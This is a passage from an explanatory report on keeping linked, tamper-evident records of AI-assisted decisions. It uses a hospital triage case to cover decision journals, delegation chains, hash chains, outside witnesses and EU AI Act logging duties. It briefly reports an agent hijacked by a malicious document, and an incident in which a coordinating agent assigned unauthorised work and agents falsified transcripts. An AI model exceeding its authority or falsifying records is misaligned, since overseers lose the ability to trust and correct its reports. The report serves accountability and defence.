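The commanders described their reasoning in detail more than a year after the incidents, and Whitnall suggests that they remembered it because such events were rare. The detail is weak evidence that they remembered correctly, because he had no record of their original reasoning to compare with their accounts. The students in Fischhoff and Beyth's study would also have seemed to remember their predictions if nobody had kept the originals. Nine volunteers from one force are not enough to establish how common the problem is, but their explanations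 for the missing reasons are believable and would also apply to a busy nurse.

The College of Policing's *Record keeping*, official guidance from the professional body for policing in England and Wales, already tells commanders to record what they see, hear, say and decide, and their reasons. It also says that each level of command should keep its own log, that records should cover inactivity as well as activity, and that commanders should consult them during handovers. But Whitnall's interviews suggest that guidance alone changes little. The Queensland force had a similar written policy, but none of the nine commanders mentioned it.

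Hospitals could try to infer the reasons from data they already have. Berkhout, Smit and Versendaal (2024), in *Decision discovery using clinical decision support system decision log data*, describe hospital logs in which each entry has an identifier, a time, conditions such as the patient's temperature, and a conclusion such as a treatment. They built an algorithm that searches these entries for the rules that staff appear to follow. So far they have tested it only on artificial data about when to fit a catheter. Even if it works on real data, a rule that fits past decisions may not be the reason for any of them. Suppose a nurse accepts "routine" for every score below 0.30. The algorithm would find that rule whether the nurse had considered each case and agreed or had stopped checking them.

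### The evidence for decision journals

A decision journal is a decision log that someone keeps regularly to learn from it. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Keeping A Decision Journal* offers a typical template. The writer notes the choice to be made, the factors involved, the alternatives, the decision, the expected outcome with a percentage, and the circumstances, including their mood. Later they add what happened and what surprised them.

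There is very little direct evidence that keeping such a journal improves later decisions. The Alliance quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in favour of the practice but cites no trial. Dando and Ormerod did not compare logged investigations with unlogged ones, so they could not measure whether keeping a log helped. The closest evidence they cite is that fire commanders trained to say their thinking aloud considered goals and consequences more often and responded no more slowly. But those commanders spoke during an incident rather than keeping a journal to read later.

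The indirect argument is that people need an accurate record of their predictions to learn from them. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of someone who thought an event had a 30 per cent chance, saw it happen, and remembered having said 50 per cent. That person may resolve to prepare better for events that seem 50 per cent likely, and then be unprepared for the next one that seems only 30 per cent likely. A journal would correct this memory. It would also let a nurse check 50 decisions made with 90 per cent confidence. If specialists later agreed with only 35 of them, the nurse would know to be less confident. Someone would still have to test whether nurses would then triage better.

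A journal suits the hospital committee better than it suits the nurse, because the committee makes few decisions, each affects thousands of patients, and its members have time to write. When they raised the urgency threshold, they could have noted the alternatives, such as paying for an extra clinic, and how many urgent patients they expected the new threshold to miss. If they had set a review date six months later, they would have had to compare their estimate with the actual number. The hospital also needs a record of the nurse's reasons, even if writing them down never improves the nurse's triage, because a reviewer may have to reconstruct a particular decision.

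### An entry for AI-assisted decisions

A record of an AI-assisted decision should separate what the person thought before seeing the AI's advice from what they decided afterwards. It needs eight fields. The table shows how the entry for this patient might have looked if the triage software had hidden the score and label until the nurse entered a first judgement. The nurse uses the same 0-to-1 scale as the vendor's model.

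| Field | Possible entry for this referral | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement, before the advice | 0.32, based on the summary alone | Nurse |
| Material opened | Summary, for 18 seconds; original letter not opened | Software |
| Advice shown | Score 0.22, label "routine", no warnings | Software |
| Final decision | Routine, 0.24 | Nurse |
| Reason for accepting or overriding | "Nothing alarming. Summary looks thin, no time to open the letter." | Nurse |
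| Confidence | 70% that a specialist who read the letter would agree | Nurse |
| Expected outcome | Patient's condition stays stable until the appointment | Nurse |
| Review date | Six weeks after triage | Software |

From this entry, a reviewer would learn that the nurse first placed the patient just above the 0.30 threshold, then moved below it after seeing the score. The nurse had also noticed a problem with the summary but didn't have time to investigate. No other record in the hospital would contain either fact.

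The nurse's first judgement in this entry still depended partly on AI, because AI also wrote the summary. Hiding the score kept the nurse from copying the scoring model, but the nurse still didn't see the symptom that the summary had left out. To get an independent judgement, the hospital would have to show the nurse the original letter first, at least for some referrals. That takes longer, but the hospital would also learn how often the summaries leave something out.

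The review six weeks after triage could help the patient as well as the hospital, because the appointment would still be eight weeks away and someone could ring to ask whether anything had changed. A review after the appointment would be better for comparing the expected outcome with the real one, and the hospital could schedule both.

Reviewers can misread even a good entry if they haven't seen similar ones. After a late diagnosis, a nurse's note that the "summary looks thin" seems like a warning that the nurse ignored. But suppose the nurse had written the same thing on 200 of 1,000 routine referrals, and four of those 200 patients had turned out to need urgent care, compared with four of the other 800. Patients with thin summaries would then have been four times as likely to need urgent care, but 98 per cent of them would still have been graded correctly. The hospital should let reviewers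 search earlier entries with similar notes, including those for patients who came to no harm.

### How far the advice moved the decision

Psychologists measure how much a person relied on advice with a figure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a nurse first puts a patient's risk at 30 per cent, sees advice of 70 per cent and settles on 60 per cent. The weight is (60 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.75, so the nurse moved three-quarters of the way towards the advice. A weight of 0 means the nurse kept the first estimate, and 1 means the nurse adopted the advice completely. The weight is negative if the nurse moves away from the advice and greater than 1 if the nurse goes past it. In the entry above, the weight is (0.24 − 0.32) / (0.22 − 0.32) = 0.8.

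A high weight is not evidence of a mistake, because good advice deserves a lot of weight. If the nurse's errors and the model's errors are independent, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the weight that makes the combined estimate most accurate on average is:

best weight = nurse's error variance / (nurse's error variance + model's error variance)

If the nurse's errors are typically twice as large as the model's, the nurse's variance is four times as large, and the best weight is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. This happens to match the entry above, but it does not justify the nurse's decision, because the formula applies only when the errors are independent. The nurse's and the model's were not, since both worked from a summary with a symptom missing.

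Weight of advice also cannot show why someone changed their judgment. The nurse might have reconsidered the summary, or deferred to the score because disagreeing would take longer to explain. If the nurse had opened the letter after seeing the score, the letter could have caused the change. The record therefore needs to show what the nurse opened and in what order.

The formula can't be used for the many referrals where the nurse's initial estimate equals the model's advice, because it would divide by zero. When the two are close, small changes produce extreme weights. For example, an initial 30 per cent, advice of 31 and a final 33 give a weight of 3. Averages can also mislead, because a nurse who always adopts the advice and one who always ignores it have an average weight of 0.5, which describes neither of them. If nurses enter only "urgent" or "routine", the weight can't be calculated,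 but the hospital can count how often they change their grade after seeing the advice, and in which direction.

### Objections to asking people for reasons

Nurses and managers are likely to object first to the workload. Suppose the triage nurse has forty seconds for each referral and completing the form takes twenty. With 200 referrals a day, the forms would take over an hour, and the nurse would probably spend less time reading the referrals as a result. Hospital staff already deal with too many prompts. Berkhout and colleagues cite estimates that one healthcare professional may hear up to 1,000 alarms a day, 80 to 99 per cent of which need no immediate attention. Staff who hear so many alarms respond to them less often.

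The hospital can reduce the work by having software fill in whatever it can for every referral and asking the nurse for the rest on only a random one in twenty. That would be ten forms a day, taking a little over three minutes in total. Each form can have two numbers and one sentence, which the nurse could dictate. The sample would seldom include the patient under review, but it could show how nurses generally use the advice. It may still make them look more careful than they usually are. Nurses have to enter their first judgement before the advice appears, so they know which referrals are in the sample and may take more care with them.

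It would be a mistake for the hospital to record only the decisions that feel hard. The Alliance for Decision Education advises people to keep a journal only for decisions that have consequences and make them pause, which is sensible for a manager deciding whether to hire someone, but the nurse may not have paused over this patient. If nurses gave reasons only when they hesitated or overrode the software, the hospital would learn little about cases where they accepted bad advice without noticing.

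Some people will also write defensively. Dando and Ormerod warn that detectives may leave out anything that could damage the prosecution, and they doubt that moving the logs online would change this. A nurse who expects a disciplinary hearing has a similar reason to write "summary reviewed, no concerns" every time. Requiring everyone to enter a confidence figure can make doubt an ordinary part of the form, so that 70 per cent does not look like an admission of fault. Managers can also tell staff in advance who will read the entries and why, and act on the complaints they find there. If twenty nurses write that they have no time to open letters and the rota stays the same, they will soon stop writing such notes. But managers should not promise that the entries will remain private, because courts may be able to demand them. None of these measures removes the incentive to write defensively,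 so a reviewer should not take an absence of recorded doubts as proof that nobody had any.

A harder problem is that people may invent reasons after they have decided. Several of Whitnall's commanders wrote their logs when they already knew how the incident had ended, sometimes more than two hours afterward. The hospital can deal with this by having the software timestamp every entry and label later additions. Timestamps don't help with the much harder case of someone who clicks "routine" out of habit and thinks of a respectable reason a second later.

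The reviewer can still compare the stated reason with what the nurse did. If the reason is "letter confirms no urgent symptoms" and the software shows that nobody opened the letter, the reason is false or based on another source. A nurse whose first judgement was 0.32, and who then saw a score of 0.22 and ended at 0.24, was probably influenced by the score, even if the written reason does not mention it. A reason recorded at the time is better than one given months later, but reviewers should still check it.

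Staff may also click through the form without thinking. If the software offers a list of reasons with "agree with AI assessment" at the top, staff will probably choose that one most of the time. The designers can leave every option unselected by default, change the order, and ask for something specific, such as the one fact in the referral that mattered most. A nurse can still get round this by pasting in the same fact each time.

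An automatic check of viewing time is harder to satisfy by habit and takes the nurse no effort. It can disprove a claim to have read a letter but cannot prove one. Most people need about a minute to read a 300-word letter, so a nurse who had it open for three seconds did not read it all. But a letter that was open for five minutes may have been on the screen while the nurse answered the phone, and nurses who know that the software is timing them may simply leave letters open. Managers should look at the whole team's viewing times before they ask one nurse to explain three seconds, because the figures may show that nobody on the shift had time to read the letters.

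## Keeping records linked and intact across organisations

The run records, the system history and the nurse's entry are stored in different systems, some of which belong to other companies. A reviewer can use them together only if they are linked, and can rely on them only if any later change would be detectable.

### How copying breaks the chain

Suppose the family doctor rings six weeks after the referral to say the patient is getting worse. A clerk copies the AI summary out of the triage software and pastes it into a ticket asking someone to look again. The ticket desk forwards the text to the vendor's support team, which opens a case in its own system. Because the clerk copied only the text, both the ticket and the vendor's case lack the model version, the time of the run and the referral number.

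Months later, a reviewer who finds the ticket can't tell which run produced the summary, or whether the clerk trimmed a line. A search for the patient's name may return two referrals. Nian, Cao and colleagues regard this as normal in systems that involve several companies, each of which may hold only part of the trace. In *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), they add that nobody can restore the lost link from ordinary text alone.

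### A reference that travels with the case

The simplest remedy is a case identifier, which the hospital creates when the letter arrives and every later system copies unchanged. The other systems can keep their own numbers as long as they also store the hospital's. At each handoff, the receiver notes which of the sender's records the material came from:

| System | Its own number | Case identifier | Came from |
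|---|---|---|---|
| Triage software | T-5512 | K7Q4 | Scanned letter L-0931 |
| Ticket desk | 88014 | K7Q4 | T-5512 |
| Vendor's support system | V-207 | K7Q4 | 88014 |

A reviewer can follow the last column from the vendor's case back to the letter. Without that column, the reviewer would know that all three records concerned the same referral, but not whether the ticket contained this summary or one from a second run.

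People will keep copying text, so the summary should end with a visible line such as "Ref K7Q4 / T-5512". The reference should be random, not the patient's health number. Abak (2026) warns in *AIREP*, which specifies a record format for AI decisions, that stable identifiers help auditors but also let others track people across systems.

Software can also reject material that arrives without its links. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes checking that every AI-generated item links to the model version, the prompt version, the retrieved sources and any human edits before it enters the official record. The paper illustrates the design with worked examples but does not report a trial. A hurried hospital clerk might get round the check by retyping an AI-generated summary as an ordinary note, which the record would then wrongly attribute to the clerk.

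### Identifying the model and the agent

A version number identifies the software but not the particular run. *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, a 2026 paper on agent identity, calls such labels partial identifiers because two agents from the same release share a version tag and a fingerprint of the model's weights. The paper treats both as ways of grouping agents. A reviewer can use them to find every run of a faulty version, but needs a more specific identifier to find a single agent that misbehaved because a malicious document had hijacked it.

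*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session, and compares it to the tail number of a particular Boeing 747. The identifier can link to information such as who runs the system, earlier incidents, and which instance created this one. If an agent starts twenty helpers and one of them discloses a patient's letter, an investigator could trace that helper to its parent, but only if someone recorded the link when the helper started. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) noted that there was no established method for determining when one agent had created another.

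An identifier also has to be hard to fake. An attacker might alter a genuine one in transit, invent one in another company's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Digital signatures help against the first two, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that attackers can also steal identifiers. *AIP* (2026) reports that agents using A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, declared their own identities and nobody else verified them. Until someone does, a reviewer should treat an agent's name in a log as unverified.

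### Recording who authorised whom

A reviewer needs to know who allowed an agent to act, as well as which agent acted. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording this with three digital tokens. One identifies the user and another the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. It can also include an address for logs.

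In one of their examples, a doctor's AI agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process because it handles only text. Its diagnosis comes with a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. A delegation token could have conveyed the agent's text-only limit to the portal and prompted a human review. The token would also have helped an investigator, since a log based on the doctor's credentials might wrongly show that the doctor had opened the video.

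Agents can delegate to other agents, so the record has to cover each step. *SentinelAgent* (2026) defines a delegation chain by three conditions: it starts with a human, whoever receives authority at one step is the one who passes it on at the next, and every token after the first contains a fingerprint of the token before it. *AGENTCAP* (2026) adds that a step may narrow authority but never widen it. If the hospital replaced its fixed pipeline with agents, a chain might look like this:

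| From | To | Permitted actions | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage manager | Sorting agent | Read letters, write summaries, propose grades | 30 June |
| Sorting agent | Summarising agent | Read letters, write summaries | 6 p.m. today |
| Summarising agent | Translation agent | Read letters | In one hour |

If the translation agent proposed a grade, it would exceed its authority. *AGENTCAP*'s software checks the chain from the last step back to the first, including whether anyone has withdrawn a permission, and never relies on the result of an earlier check.

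The chain also depends on whether the triage manager had the authority to start it. *Provable Authority* (2026) uses a single register with numbered versions to look up both staff and agents, so a reviewer could find out who was entitled to authorise what on the day in question.

A complete chain of tokens shows what an agent was allowed to do, but not what it did. In the OpenAI incident, a coordinating agent assigned work that nobody had authorised. Signed delegations would have shown reviewers clearly that it lacked authority, but other agents might still have followed the coordinating agent's messages. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to know whether identity and delegation schemes would be effective or practical on a large scale.

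### Getting the order of events right

Suppose the triage software's clock is accurate but the document server's clock is two minutes slow. The nurse accepts "routine" at 14:03 and opens the letter at 14:04, which the server records as 14:02. The combined records wrongly show that the nurse read the letter first, as the rule requires. If the server's clock were fast, the records could wrongly show that a nurse who had followed the rule had broken it.

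The hospital and its suppliers should set their clocks automatically from the same reference time and log every correction. They should also store times in Coordinated Universal Time, because local clocks repeat an hour when summer time ends. If every clock is within one second of the true time, two entries more than two seconds apart are certainly in the right order. Reviewers need other evidence to establish the order of entries closer together.

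Links between records can show the order of events. If the booking record contains the number of the consultant's signature record, the signature came first, whatever the clocks showed. The sending system should also log when it sent something, and the receiving system should log when it arrived. If a letter appears to have arrived before it was sent, at least one clock is wrong.

### Access to the provider's records

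The hospital can keep copies of the text it sends and the scores it gets back, but some records exist only at the vendor. Chan, Ezell and colleagues note that both the company running an agent (the deployer) and the companies whose tools it uses can keep logs. The deployer's log gives a better picture of the agent's overall behaviour, while a tool provider's log shows more clearly what the tool did.

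Either log may be missing because a customer asked for privacy. Google's "no-logging" option, for example, kept logs for only 72 hours.

Contracts are the place to set record-keeping duties between organisations. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document for public buyers, not an official Commission position. It requires the system to be able to record events automatically. The supplier must keep the logs it controls for the length of the contract and hand them over at the end. Optional clauses provide real-time access to the logs and require the supplier to help explain the AI's role in an individual decision.

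These terms would help the hospital but leave gaps. A supplier does not have to keep logs that another company controls, and the vendor may well run its model on someone else's servers. Without the optional access, the hospital might not see any logs until the contract ended. The clauses also have a light version for systems outside the high-risk category. *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* criticises it for having no default terms on compliance and audit, which leaves each buyer to write them.

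A hospital negotiating its own contract could ask for:

- the exact model version and the hospital's case identifier in every log entry
- copies of the relevant logs within, say, five working days of a request
- a hold on deletion as soon as the hospital reports a possible incident
- the same terms from the vendor's own suppliers
- notice before the vendor changes or retires a model

The retention period should be longer than harm usually takes to come to light, and some laws set a minimum. A small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get all this from a large vendor, in which case it should save as much as it can itself.

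### Making changes visible

A hash chain is the usual protection against someone quietly rewriting a record. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and adding even one space to a text changes it completely. The hospital could check the ticket by comparing the hash of the pasted summary with the hash of the stored one. If they match, nobody altered the summary on the way.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

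h(i) = H(e(i), h(i−1))

Here e(i) is the i-th entry, h(i−1) is the previous hash, and H is the hash function. The chain begins with an agreed starting value, h(0).

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function: add the entry to seven times the previous hash and keep the last two digits. The starting value is 0. Each entry is a single number:

| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Number after the change | Recalculated hash |
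|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vendor's model gives a score of 0.22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 2. Nurse has the letter open, in seconds | 0 | 54 | **45** | **99** |
| 3. Consultant signs a batch of referrals | 40 | 18 | 40 | **33** |

The original calculation for the nurse's entry is 0 + 7 × 22 = 154, which gives 54. For the consultant's entry, it is 40 + 7 × 54 = 418, which gives 18.

After the late diagnosis, someone changes the nurse's 0 seconds to 45. If they leave the stored hash at 54, a check fails at entry 2, because 45 + 154 = 199, so the hash should now be 99. If they also replace 54 with 99, the check fails at entry 3, because 40 + 7 × 99 = 733, so the hash should be 33, but the file still has 18. To hide the change, they must recalculate every hash from the nurse's entry to the end of the log.

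The toy function makes it easy to find two inputs with the same hash, which a real one must prevent. If the forger had written 100 seconds, the hash would still have been 54 and nobody would have noticed. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs and was designed to prevent anyone from finding two inputs with the same output.

### Signatures and outside witnesses

An administrator who controls the whole file can still recalculate every hash in the chain. The rewritten chain, with hashes 22, 99 and 33, is consistent, so a reviewer could detect the change only by finding the old final hash, 18, somewhere the administrator could not reach.

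Digital signatures make this kind of rewriting harder. The signer uses a secret key to produce a signature for each entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An administrator without the secret key can recalculate the hashes but can't sign them. If the document server signs the nurse's viewing time, a manager with access to the log but not to the server's secret key can't forge a replacement.

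Nian and colleagues rank protection for logs on four levels: none, append-only (entries can't be deleted or reordered), hash-chained, and signed. Signing, the top level, lets an outsider check the log without relying on the system that produced it. But whoever holds the signing key can rewrite the log and sign it again, so signing doesn't stop a hospital that controls its own keys from altering its own records.

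The hospital needs an outside witness for that. It could, for example, send its latest hash every hour to an independent organisation, which would sign it with the time and keep a copy. If the witness holds 18 and the hospital later produces a chain ending in 33, the hospital has changed something. The witness learns nothing about the patients, since it receives only a hash. The signed time also shows that the entries existed by then, which a timestamp from the hospital's own clock can't prove.

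| Protection | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Exposes an edit, insertion, deletion or change of order inside the chain | Someone who controls the file recalculates every hash or cuts entries off the end |
| Signature | Ties each entry to a key, so others cannot rewrite it | The holder or thief of the key signs a new version |
| Outside witness | Exposes rewriting or cutting of anything before the last witnessed hash | Someone changes newer entries, or the witness is dishonest |

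A dishonest witness could sign two conflicting versions and show each to a different party. Using several witnesses, or publishing the hashes where everyone can compare them, reduces this risk. With hourly witnessing, someone who acts quickly can still rewrite up to an hour of entries. A late diagnosis takes months to emerge, so the entries would have been in the witness's records long before then.

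### AuditWeave and AIREP

Two recent tools apply these ideas to AI decisions. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small software library for reviewers to trace a conclusion back to its evidence. The library links each event to the events it depended on, and it has six types of event: a source, a retrieval, a data transformation, a model's output, a decision, and a person's sign-off. In the hospital example, a reviewer could start from the consultant's signature and list everything it depended on, back to the letter.

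The chain takes very little time to run. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 without the hashes, and checking 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. Nakrani also made 2,000 random alterations, split equally among edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings. The software detected every one, though this mainly confirms that the code works, because any correct hash chain would do the same. Nakrani leaves signatures and outside anchoring to future work, so someone who controls the storage can still recalculate the chain.

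Abak's AIREP uses hash chains and signatures, and its highest level of assurance also requires an independent witness. AIREP keeps separate records of four events that ordinary logs often merge. The decision record contains the system's decision, and the control record contains the instruction that followed. The execution record contains what the executing system reports it did, and the effect record contains what someone later observed.

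Suppose the nurse had changed this patient's grade to "urgent", but the booking system never received the instruction. A single entry reading "upgraded to urgent" would suggest the hospital had dealt with the problem. With AIREP, a reviewer would find a decision and perhaps a record that the triage software sent the instruction, but no receipt from the booking system and no new appointment. AIREP also compares the hash of the authorised action with the hash of the action carried out. If the nurse authorised an appointment within two weeks and the booking system made one for week 14, the hashes would differ.

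| | AuditWeave | AIREP |
|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Tracing a conclusion to its sources | Checking whether a decision took effect |
| Hash chain | Yes | Yes |
| Signatures | Planned | Yes |
| Outside witness | Planned | Yes, at the highest level |
| What its developer tested | Speed and detection of alterations | Correctness, but not speed or large-scale use |

AIREP is the better fit for records that cross between companies, because a hospital can't supervise a vendor's storage, but it is still experimental. An outside developer's program for checking AIREP records gave the expected result in 17 of 18 cases, and Abak attributes the mismatch to an error in the expected result. The developer had the expected results in advance, and no outsider has yet written records in the current version for another outsider's program to check. Neither tool has evidence from a real investigation.

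Both tools let an organisation store a document's hash and keep the document elsewhere, which helps with confidentiality. But hashing does not hide a value that is easy to guess. The vendor's scores have two decimal places, so there are only 101 possible scores from 0 to 1. Anyone who obtained a hash computed from only the score could hash all 101 and find the match.

Signing and chaining records also seems fast enough to do while an agent works. The tool that Nian and colleagues tested does both with a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of 1,000 actions took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. It also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless actions. But it did not capture the full delegation chain, so the signed record is incomplete.

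### What an intact record leaves open

An intact entry can still be false. If the triage software wrongly recorded that the nurse had opened the letter, a hash chain would preserve the error. Nakrani assumes that whoever records an event does so honestly, and Abak notes that someone with a valid key can sign a false report. In the OpenAI incident, agents falsified parts of some transcripts, and a signature added afterwards would have protected the false text along with the rest.

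A chain of records kept by one party also cannot establish that nothing was left out, as Zhao's proof implies. If the system numbers each run before it starts, a jump from 5511 to 5513 shows that something is missing, but a run that never received a number leaves no gap.

The vendor's log can serve as a second record. Suppose the hospital's log shows 212 requests to the vendor on one day and the vendor's log shows 211. A reviewer could use the case identifiers to find the request missing from the vendor's log. It may never have arrived, or the vendor may have lost or removed the entry. If the hospital also has a score for that referral, the request probably arrived. Matching logs are good evidence that the records are complete, unless both organisations had a reason to omit the same event.

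### When the logs are missing

Sometimes only the pasted text survives. If the organisations planned for this, the text itself may contain evidence of which agent wrote it. Nian, Cao and colleagues give each agent a secret key that slightly changes its odds of choosing particular tokens. Readers shouldn't notice the change, which made no significant difference to accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems. An auditor with the keys can then test which one best fits each part of the text.

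A simplified version shows why this works. An agent's key marks half of all possible next words as "favoured", a different half each time, and the agent picks a favoured word 60 per cent of the time. A 400-word text by someone else would contain about 200 favoured words by chance, with a standard deviation of 10. The same length of text by this agent would contain about 240, four standard deviations more. In 100 words the gap is only two standard deviations, so short texts give weaker evidence.

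The real method gives every token a score for each agent and averages the scores over a moving window of 64 tokens. It marks a boundary between two writers wherever the best-fitting agent changes.

The researchers report two results that are easy to confuse:

| | Token attribution | Agent-level attribution of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which agent wrote this token? | Which agent was responsible for the failed task? |
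| Test material | Conversations among four to six agents | Transcripts of failed tasks, with agent names removed |
| Result with signals | 0.818 to 0.867 correct | 21.51% to 24.45% correct |
| Comparison | Below 0.33 for language models guessing from the text | 0% to 4.17% without signals |

For the second result, the method first worked out who had written what, and then a language model judged which agent had caused the failure. Even with the names left in to show who wrote each passage, the language model was right only 33 to 54 per cent of the time. The figure of 21.51 to 24.45 per cent can therefore reflect errors in judging fault as well as in identifying writers, and does not mean that the signals misidentified the writer in more than three-quarters of cases.

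The signals survived some ordinary editing. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders made little difference, which would matter to a hospital sending text to an outside reviewer. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced token accuracy by more than five percentage points. Heavier rewriting weakens the signals further, and the researchers did not test deliberate removal or forgery. Every agent has to use the method from the start, so nobody can apply it to text written before a supplier joined the scheme.

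In the hospital, the method would not work on the vendor's score, because "0.22" is too short to contain a signal. A two-sentence summary might also be shorter than one 64-token window. If a reviewer found a longer summary in an old ticket, they could use a match to identify which supplier's system had probably written it, then ask that supplier for any surviving logs.

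## Legal duties to log, keep, disclose and report

The law partly determines whether a supplier still has its logs when a reviewer asks for them. The European Union's 2024 AI Act creates logging, retention, reporting and explanation duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, but most of these duties don't apply yet. Data protection law already gives people access to some records about themselves and limits what an organisation may record.

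### What is in force now

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, is high-risk if an outside body must assess the product.

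The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems just before the first of them was due to apply. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the quality management standard as finished and the rest as in development.

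| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Automatic logging (Article 12) and keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Reporting serious incidents (Article 73) | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Explaining decisions to affected people (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Access to personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 25 May 2018 |

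Articles 73 and 86 have formally applied since August because the Omnibus did not postpone them. However, it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and it exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. As a result, the two articles seem to apply to almost no systems today.

The exemption covers a type of system rather than each copy, so a vendor could sell an unchanged system to a new hospital in 2029 without taking on the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption's reach will depend largely on what regulators count as a significant change, since suppliers of hosted language models update them often.

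Suppose the invented hospital is in Ireland, where the AI Act applies and the courts follow the common law. The vendor's scoring model is probably a medical device, so its logging duty would start in August 2028. The summariser might not be high-risk if its supplier sells it as general office software. The Act would then require logs of the score but not of the summary that left out the symptom. However, the hospital could bring the summariser under the logging duty without meaning to, because an organisation that puts a general tool to a high-risk use can legally become its provider, with all of a provider's duties.

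### What the logs must contain and how long they last

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These are events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, or that help the provider and the deployer to monitor the system. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

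Even this list leaves out the verifiers' reasons. Other articles require that people be able to oversee and override a high-risk system, but none requires them to record why they did or didn't override it. The hospital could therefore comply fully without recording what was on the screen, why the committee raised the threshold, or that the nurse thought the summary lacked detail.

The omission makes some sense in a law about products, because a manufacturer can't build software to record a nurse's reasoning. According to the European Commission's *Recital 71*, the records are meant to help assess whether a system complies and to monitor it after sale. Reconstructing one patient's referral is a different purpose.

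Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that minimum. The duty does not cover logs that another company controls, and the same is true of the Commission's model contract clauses.

Six months is a short time for a hospital to keep logs. This patient waited 14 weeks for an appointment, so the logs would have had about 12 weeks left when a specialist first saw the patient. Irish law generally allows two years to bring a personal injury claim, counted from when the person knew of the injury. If the patient learned of the delay at the appointment, a hospital that kept logs for only six months would delete them about 21 months before that deadline. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten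 years, so a reviewer could still read how the scoring model was supposed to work, but not what it did with this referral.

The hospital can use the Act's wording to argue for a longer period. If patients wait months for appointments, a period that suits the system's purpose has to cover the wait and some time for any harm to come to light.

### Reporting a serious incident

The provider, not the deployer, normally has to report a serious incident to the national authority. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires a report as soon as the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It also sets outer limits, which run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

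| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of people's rights under EU law | 2 days |

Few organisations could reconstruct a chain of responsibility in 15 days, but the article allows an incomplete first report followed by a full one. Article 26 separately requires the deployer to tell the provider immediately. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it must report to the authority itself.

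Article 73 also protects evidence. While investigating an incident, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that corrected its model before telling them, then tried to reproduce the error, could break this rule. It is unclear from the article whether the rule covers an ordinary scheduled update, which could destroy the same evidence.

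The late diagnosis would probably not be reported under Article 73 of the AI Act. For AI systems that are medical devices, the article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Harm to patients' health is reported through the separate system for medical devices, so a reviewer who searched only the AI Act reports would probably miss the late diagnosis.

The Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on these reports. It opened a consultation on a draft on 26 September 2025, with early warning and accountability among the stated purposes (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission appears not to have published it by early December 2026.

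### Who owes the explanation and who has the evidence

*Article 86* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers decisions that a deployer makes based on a high-risk system's output. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a human made the final decision, its main elements would surely include that human's reasons. A deployer may therefore have to explain reasons that Article 12 did not require anyone to record.

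Ana Jankov and Piernot write in their analysis *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, 25 November 2026) that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or the later processing.

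The hospital has the same problem:

| What an explanation would need | Who has it |
|---|---|
| The letter, the summary and the score | The hospital |
| The summariser's exact version | Its supplier, if anyone |
| Why that summary scored 0.22 | The scoring vendor |
| Why the threshold was 0.30 | The committee, perhaps in its minutes |
| Why "routine" seemed right | The triage nurse |

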